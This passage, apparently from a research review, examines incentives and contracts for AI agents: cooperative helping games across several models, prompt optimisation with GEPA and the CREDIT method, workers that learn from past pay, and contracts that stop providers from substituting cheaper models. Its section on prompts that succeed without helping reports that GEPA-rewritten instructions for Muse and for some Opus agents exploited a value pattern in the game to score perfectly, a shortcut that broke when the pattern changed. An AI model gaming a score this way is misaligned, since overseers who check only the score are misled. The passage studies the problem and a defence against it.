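With the scripted partner, helping always produces team success and not helping always prevents it. The model chooses the right option for its own case either way. Malenfant varied the share α of the team bonus that goes to the model. The bonus totals 1 across the two agents, so helping earns the model 0.15 + α − k and answering its own question earns it 0.50. Helping therefore pays when

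α > 0.35 + k

With k = 0.10, the boundary is 0.45. A model with a share of 0.40 earns 0.45 by helping and 0.50 by not helping. If its share is 0.50, it earns 0.55 by helping. Helping raises the pair's total by 0.70 whatever the share is.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine costs. Three models switched to helping very near the predicted share. The table gives the average distance between the predicted share and the share at which each model helped half the time. The other columns show how often it helped when helping would lower its payoff by 0.05, leave it unchanged, or raise it by 0.05.

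| Model | Average error in the share | Loses 0.05 | No difference | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0.0% | 68.9% | 100.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 helped more than half the time at every share and cost, so Malenfant could not locate a boundary for them. Muse helped 23 percentage points more often at high shares than at low ones. Fable helped about as often at low shares as at high ones, and it helped in 97.9% of cases where helping reduced its payoff.

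Fable correctly answered every question about which action paid more, so it had not misread the payoffs. In their written explanations, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent away from the unsafe option. Opus helped in 46.3% of losing cases but in only 14.8% of those closest to the boundary, so it must have helped more often when the loss was larger. A simple trade-off between its own payoff and its partner's would not explain this pattern.

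All five models could evidently calculate what was in their own interest, but they differed in how far they acted on it. Fable is the better worker for a manager who wants help that the contract does not reward, and a contract designed for a selfish worker would reward it more than necessary.

### Free play between two copies

When a model controls both agents, an agent gains from helping only if its partner is likely to help too. The table gives an agent's payoff with k = 0.10 and equal shares.

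| | Partner helps | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents helping is an equilibrium, and so is neither helping. An agent should help only if it thinks the probability that its partner will help is above 0.9. If k is between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents are better off when both help than when neither does, but each can gain by no longer helping while the other continues.

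Malenfant ran 45 games with each model at each cost.

| Model | Helped, k = 0.10 | Helped, k = 0.40 | Both chose the right option, k = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 4.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 13.3% | 77.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44.4% | 24.4% | 20.0% |
| Fable 5 | 26.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sol still helped 70% of the time at k = 0.30, although two selfish agents could not sustain helping when k was above 0.15. Sol behaved more like one party choosing the better joint outcome than like two selfish agents.

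Fable had helped the scripted partner almost regardless of payoff, but here it helped in only 56% of cases even when a lookup was free (k = 0). By k = 0.15 it helped in only 6%, and the two agents never both chose the right option at any value of k. Fable may have doubted that its partner would help, whereas the scripted partner was certain to cooperate. Malenfant did not test this explanation.

A model may also help rarely because it fails to follow the rules. As the cost rose from 0 to 0.40, the share of Muse's responses in a valid format fell from 72% to 3%, and Muse never earned the reward for its own question. Among the smaller models, OLMo-7B looked up the danger 77% of the time but got usable information to its partner only 11% of the time, a gap that a larger bonus for helping would not have closed.

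### Prompts that succeed without helping

Training on scripted games improved some of the smaller models. SmolLM3-3B's team success rose from 0.9% to 64.7% after it learned to imitate them. Qwen3-0.6B learned to look up dangers in 74.5% of cases, up from 0.4%, but its team success stayed below 1% because it rarely got the information to its partner.

Malenfant also used GEPA, an existing method in which a model reviews its own attempts and their scores, then rewrites its instructions without changing its weights. With the new instructions, Muse's team success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which it made a lookup fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

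Muse found that in the standard version of the game, the option with the highest visible value is always the unsafe one, so an agent can choose the second highest without any warning. An agent that looks up the danger can earn at most 0.55, whereas one that uses this shortcut can also answer its own question and earn 1.00. Malenfant had built the pattern into the game so that removing it would show which instructions depended on it.

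The next table shows Muse's team success when the highest value always marks the danger, when values and danger are unrelated, and when the lowest value marks the danger. The last row is for CREDIT, which Malenfant designed to prevent the shortcut.

| Muse's instructions | Highest value unsafe | No relation | Lowest value unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2% | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| Rewritten for the game score | 100.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
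| Rewritten with CREDIT | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The Opus results show that the same score can lead to either strategy. One of its three rewritten sets of instructions led agents to look up the danger every time, and it kept working in all three versions of the game. Agents given the other two sets hardly ever looked it up, and their results collapsed just as Muse's had. All three sets had scored 100% on team success in the original game, so anyone checking only that figure would have found them equally good.

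### How CREDIT rewards useful information

CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer) makes four versions of a puzzle with the same visible text. For each agent, either of the two highest-valued options can be unsafe, which gives 2 × 2 combinations. A fixed rule such as "take the second highest" cannot solve all four.

The method then replays each version with and without the lookup, including everything that follows from it. The value of the information to the team is

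V_i(x, h) = R(game in which agent i looks up the danger) − R(best game in which it answers its own question)

where x is the visible puzzle, h is the hidden combination and R is the game score. Agent i earns credit only if it looks up the danger in all four versions, and the credit is the smallest of the four values, or zero if that is negative. If the lookup gains 0.3 in three versions and loses 0.1 in the fourth, the agent gets no credit. This resembles a difference reward whose default action is to answer one's own question, but with the extra demand that the contribution be positive in the worst case.

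GEPA still proposes the new instructions, and CREDIT filters its proposals. CREDIT selects first for looking up the danger, then for reporting it accurately, then for heeding a warning, and finally for doing all three together. Without these stages, an agent would get no credit for a useful lookup if its partner had not yet learned to read warnings.

With CREDIT, Muse and Opus looked up the danger, passed on the information and chose correctly in every test game. OLMo-7B's team success in the standard game rose from 2.9% under ordinary GEPA to 42.2% with CREDIT. The model now looked up the danger 99% of the time, but its messages and its use of warnings were still unreliable. Gemma 4B's team success was also low, at 26.0%.

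CREDIT can also teach an agent to pay for information it does not need. When the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one, Opus could have chosen the highest-valued option without needing a warning, but it still paid for lookups in every game, and none improved the score. CREDIT also requires someone who can change the hidden facts and rerun the game, which is easy in a designed puzzle but hard in most real work.

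### Workers that learn from past pay

The models in these games read the current payoffs before they acted. A worker that learns from experience can instead keep responding to past pay. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a worker that keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and nearly always picks the action with the highest total. Several standard learning algorithms behave this way, and the paper calls them *mean-based*.

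In one example, success is worth 1 to the manager. The worker can idle at no cost and always fail, make a moderate effort that costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, or make a full effort that costs 1/2 and always succeeds. If the contract never changes, the manager does best by paying the worker either 1/3 or 2/3 for each success, and keeps 1/3 per round on average with either contract.

Suppose instead that the job lasts 100 rounds and the manager pays just over 2/3 for each success in the first 50 and nothing afterwards. The table shows the worker's running totals, leaving out the small amount above 2/3.

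| After round | Idling | Moderate effort | Full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 75 | 0 | 4.2 | −4.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −16.7 |

During the first half, the worker makes a full effort and the manager keeps 1/3 per round. When the pay stops, the total the worker would have earned from full effort falls by 1/2 per round, while the total for moderate effort falls by only 1/6. The worker therefore switches to moderate effort, which still looks better than idling because of what it would have earned in the first half. The manager gets half a success per round without paying for it until the end. The manager earns 41.7 over the 100 rounds, compared with 33.3 under the best unchanging contract, and the worker ends up with about zero.

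Guruganesh and colleagues prove that when a job can only succeed or fail, the best sequence of contracts for a manager facing such a worker pays a fixed share of the reward for part of the time and then nothing. The same holds for jobs with more outcomes if the manager uses only linear contracts. In some jobs, both sides do better than under the best unchanging contract. Expecting free work after payment stops can make it worthwhile for the manager to pay for more effort at the start, and the worker can keep part of the gain.

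The manager needs to know roughly when the job will end. If it stops rewarding the worker too early, the worker's totals run down and the worker begins to idle. If it stops too late, the worker does little work without reward. The less certain the manager is about when the job will end, the smaller the advantage it can guarantee.

A more careful learner removes the advantage entirely. For each action, it checks whether a different action would have been better in the rounds where it took that one. After the pay stops, it would find that idling beats moderate effort in the rounds where it has been making a moderate effort. The worker in Ivanov and colleagues' Markov decision processes is even harder to exploit, because it responds to the current contract and can idle as soon as the offer drops to zero.

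The weights of a language model in training carry the effects of earlier rewards, although the model keeps no such totals. After training ends, the model goes on working without any reward because no learning algorithm is running that could make it stop. If training continues after the reward for a behaviour has gone, and the behaviour still uses tokens, a decline like the worker's is likely. The theorem does not establish how fast this would happen in a neural network.

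### Contracts with whoever chooses the model

In three contract papers from 2026, the worker is the party that runs the language model, not the model itself. The danger is that this party secretly uses a cheaper model.

Sreenivas and Larson, whose operator chooses the model and the number of tokens, also allow for models that spend some tokens before they have any chance of a right answer. If a model needs b such start-up tokens, the smallest share of the answer's value at which using it breaks even is zτ, where τ is the share that would be enough without them and z is the solution above 1 of

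z − 1 − ln z = kb

As before, k is the speed at which accuracy approaches its maximum. For the larger of the two Llama models on mathematics problems, τ is about 0.05, b is 177 and z is about 2.9. The start-up tokens therefore roughly triple the minimum share, to about 0.15.

The learning algorithm that stood in for the operator was also tested on other models and questions. Over 2,000 rounds with random shares, it learned to switch from a smaller DeepSeek model to a larger one at a share of 0.82, although the theory predicted 0.73. For the two Llama models, the predicted switching point rose from 0.37 on mathematics to 0.59 on questions from many subjects, and the algorithm learned to switch at 0.63. In another pairing, the better model's start-up tokens were so expensive that even the full value of the answer would not have justified using it, and the algorithm always picked the weaker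 model. A customer therefore cannot rely on one share to secure the better model for every task.

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the worker is a provider, and the customer cannot see which model it chooses. The customer first sees a cheap signal about the work and then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection.

In one case, the provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The cheap signal was whether the answer exceeded 250 characters, and in an inspection a person compared the answer with a reference answer. An answer judged better than the reference was worth $2 to the customer. Under the best contract, the customer inspected only short answers, paying $0.47 for those judged better than the reference and $0.03 for any long answer. The provider then did best by using GPT-4o, and the customer was left with $1.00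 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract without selective inspection. Length was informative because GPT-4o Mini, though cheaper, tended to write longer answers.

The cost of inspection can also use up the whole gain from good work. In an example by Saig and colleagues, good work is worth 2 and costs the provider 1, and only an inspection costing 1 can identify it. The customer's net gain is zero whether or not it pays for good work.

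Random inspection could reduce the customer's inspection costs. If the customer inspects half as often and doubles the payment after a good inspection, the provider's expected pay from each model stays the same and the inspection bill halves. Repeating this step drives the bill towards zero, but the provider then depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payment. Saig and colleagues rule this out by assuming either that the customer cannot commit to how often it will inspect, or that an inspection can never increase the payment.

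In both papers, what the customer is buying is fixed in advance. But many customers can cancel at any time, and the provider does not know when they will. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that familiar contracts can fail in this setting, where the provider is again the worker.

Suppose the customer pays for each success and leaves after the first one. The provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower cost per success. On the coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus cost 3.36 times as much per task. The provider would therefore use Sonnet, because each success cost about 2.75 times as much with Opus. If the customer instead pays only for an unbroken run of successes and leaves after the first failure, the customer never pays, so the provider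 again uses the cheaper model.

Their contract compares how likely the whole record of results is under each model. With s₁ to s_t as the results so far, it computes

M = [P_cheap(s₁)/P_promised(s₁)] × … × [P_cheap(s_t)/P_promised(s_t)]

and pays a fixed amount B when the customer leaves, provided that M is no greater than 1. For these two models, each success multiplies M by 0.82 and each failure multiplies it by 1.28. One success and one failure give 1.05, so the provider gets nothing. Two successes and one failure give 0.86, so it gets B. If the customer leaves after the first failure, a provider using Opus collects B 37% of the time and one using Sonnet 25% of the time, which restores an incentive to use Opus.

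Velasevic and colleagues prove that no contract that works for every permitted stopping rule has a smaller maximum payment, which is

B = the largest value, over all stopping rules, of (extra cost of the promised model) ÷ (difference between the two distributions of records)

The difference here is the largest gap between the probabilities the two models give any set of records. For the customer who leaves after the first failure, it is 0.37 − 0.25 = 0.12. The extra cost is 6.6 times Sonnet's cost per task, so B has to be about 54 times Sonnet's cost. A provider that uses Opus then receives an average of 20 times Sonnet's cost per task for work that costs it 8.6 times as much as Sonnet. Protecting against every possible way of leaving is expensive when two models perform this similarly.

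An honest provider also goes unpaid whenever bad luck makes its record look like the cheaper model's. The customer can limit the chance of this to α, no matter when it leaves, by raising the cutoff for M from 1 to 1/α, but B then has to be higher. The customer also needs to know both models' success rates. If it doesn't know them, it can instead use a running score that rises when quality is below a promised level and falls when quality is above it.

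In a calculation based on public benchmark results, a contract designed to get the provider to use Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of one older model also discouraged it from substituting any other Claude model on the leaderboard. The calculation assumes that the provider knows each model's cost and success rate and maximises its profit. Neither Velasevic and colleagues nor Saig and colleagues tested whether a real provider would change its model in response to such a contract.
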